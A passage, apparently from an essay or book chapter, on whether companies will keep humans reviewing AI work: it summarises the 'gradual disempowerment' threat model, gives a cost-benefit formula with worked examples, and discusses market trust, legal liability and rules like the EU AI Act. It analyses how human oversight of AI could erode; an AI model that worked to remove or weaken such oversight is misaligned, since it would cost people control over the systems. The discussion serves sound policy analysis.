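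Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to all of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government in small steps, without any AI seizing power or any single dramatic advance. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens employed or content. Changes in one institution can also affect others, as when companies that profit from automation fund campaigns against rules that would slow it.

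Each step could look sensible to the people taking it, and output could grow the whole time. Good results for companies therefore don't refute the argument, which is about control parity. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing such an outcome would take international coordination, extensive regulation and new research.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. If AI stopped improving before it could do the last human tasks, people would remain the bottleneck, and institutions would still need them. The assumption looks reasonable for the next few years, given how quickly AI has improved lately, but it is harder to defend over the decades that a gradual process might take.

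### When a person is worth the delay

A company that cares only about money should keep a person in the process when the loss that person is expected to prevent is greater than the cost of waiting for them. For a reviewer who checks an AI's work, the condition is

r × d × L > t × (w + k)

where

- r is the chance that the AI's work contains a serious mistake;
- d is the share of those mistakes that the reviewer catches;
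- L is what an uncaught mistake costs the company;
- t is the number of hours the review takes;
- w is the reviewer's hourly pay;
- k is what the company loses for each hour of delay.

Suppose AI writes a company's software updates, and 2 percent of them contain a serious mistake that costs $50,000. A reviewer catches half of these mistakes, which prevents an average loss of $500 per update. The review takes four hours, the reviewer earns $80 an hour and each hour of delay costs $20, so the review costs $400 and is worth doing. Small changes can reverse this:

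| What changes | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Keep the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 | $400 | Yes |
| AI makes half as many serious mistakes | $250 | $400 | No |
| Rivals get faster, so an hour's delay costs $60 | $500 | $560 | No |
| AI makes half as many mistakes, but each costs ten times as much | $2,500 | $400 | Yes |
| AI makes half as many mistakes, and better tools cut the review to one hour | $250 | $100 | Yes |
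| The same, but the reviewer catches only one mistake in ten | $50 | $100 | No |

Better AI doesn't always weaken the case for a human reviewer. As AI improves, companies give it bigger jobs, so the mistakes that remain may do more damage. AI can also help people review faster. But the situation in the last row may become common, because once AI stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are those a person is least likely to notice.

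A company always loses more by being slow when its rivals are faster, but how much more varies widely. In securities trading, a few seconds can decide who gets a good price, while a company that builds bridges loses little if an engineer spends another day on the plans.

The calculation leaves out the harm reviewers do by rejecting good work, and including it would make them look worse. It also treats catching mistakes as the only value reviewers add. A person who decides what the update should do may be worth keeping even if the AI never makes a mistake.

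### Markets, trust and the law

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies that give up control of AI too early to do badly in the market, because a poorly controlled system will make too many costly mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have done worse than careful ones. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, after a serious accident in 2023. Waymo, which had a better record, expanded. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI.

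This is good evidence that customers and regulators can make safety profitable. But competition favoured Waymo, the safer company, and still removed the driver, because Waymo could achieve safety through years of testing and staff who assist the cars remotely. Markets may therefore make AI more reliable without keeping people in any particular job.

Grace argues that employers will hesitate to use agents whose values they can't verify. In the formula above, an employer who doesn't know r has to allow for the possibility that it is high. A good record reduces this doubt, but only slowly when the concern is disasters. As a rule of thumb, if an agent has done n similar tasks without a serious failure, the employer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. At that confidence, ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million tasks without a serious failure,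 and even then the agent might behave differently in a situation unlike any of those tasks.

Trust should protect routine human work for only a short time, since agents can build a track record of thousands of routine tasks in a few days. The protection should last longer in work where failures are rare and severe, such as running a power grid. But a company under competitive pressure may not wait for the evidence, and one that has avoided failure by luck will look much like one that is safe.

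Legal liability affects L, the cost of a mistake to the company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave them wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Liability matters most when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose the company pays $20,000 of the $50,000 that each faulty update costs, and its customers lose the other $30,000. The reviewer still prevents $500 of damage per update, but only $200 of it is the company's. If a review costs $400, the company will remove the reviewer, even though the company and its customers together would be better off keeping them. The company has reason to keep the reviewer if the law makes it pay the full $50,000.

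But a company can reduce its losses from liability by buying insurance or a better AI. Laws protect a person's job more directly when they require a person to be involved. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment. The danger is that a company will give the job to someone as rushed as the supermarket manager with 400 orders to sign. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

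A rule that gives reviewers enough time also reduces the cost of delay if it applies to every competitor, because much of that cost comes from rivals who don't wait. In the example, if a common rule brought the cost of an hour's delay back down from $60 to $20, the reviewer would be worth keeping again. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators can use such rules to stop races to cut safety, one industry at a time.

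Common rules are also the most direct answer to gradual disempowerment. A company that removes one reviewer doesn't noticeably reduce humanity's influence, so it has no reason to count that loss. But together, companies could remove far more people than anyone would have chosen. A rule can correct this only for the companies it covers. It works well for hospitals, whose patients mostly live nearby, and for airlines, which need permission to land. It works less well for software and research, because a company in another country can do the work without the human step and sell the result anywhere.
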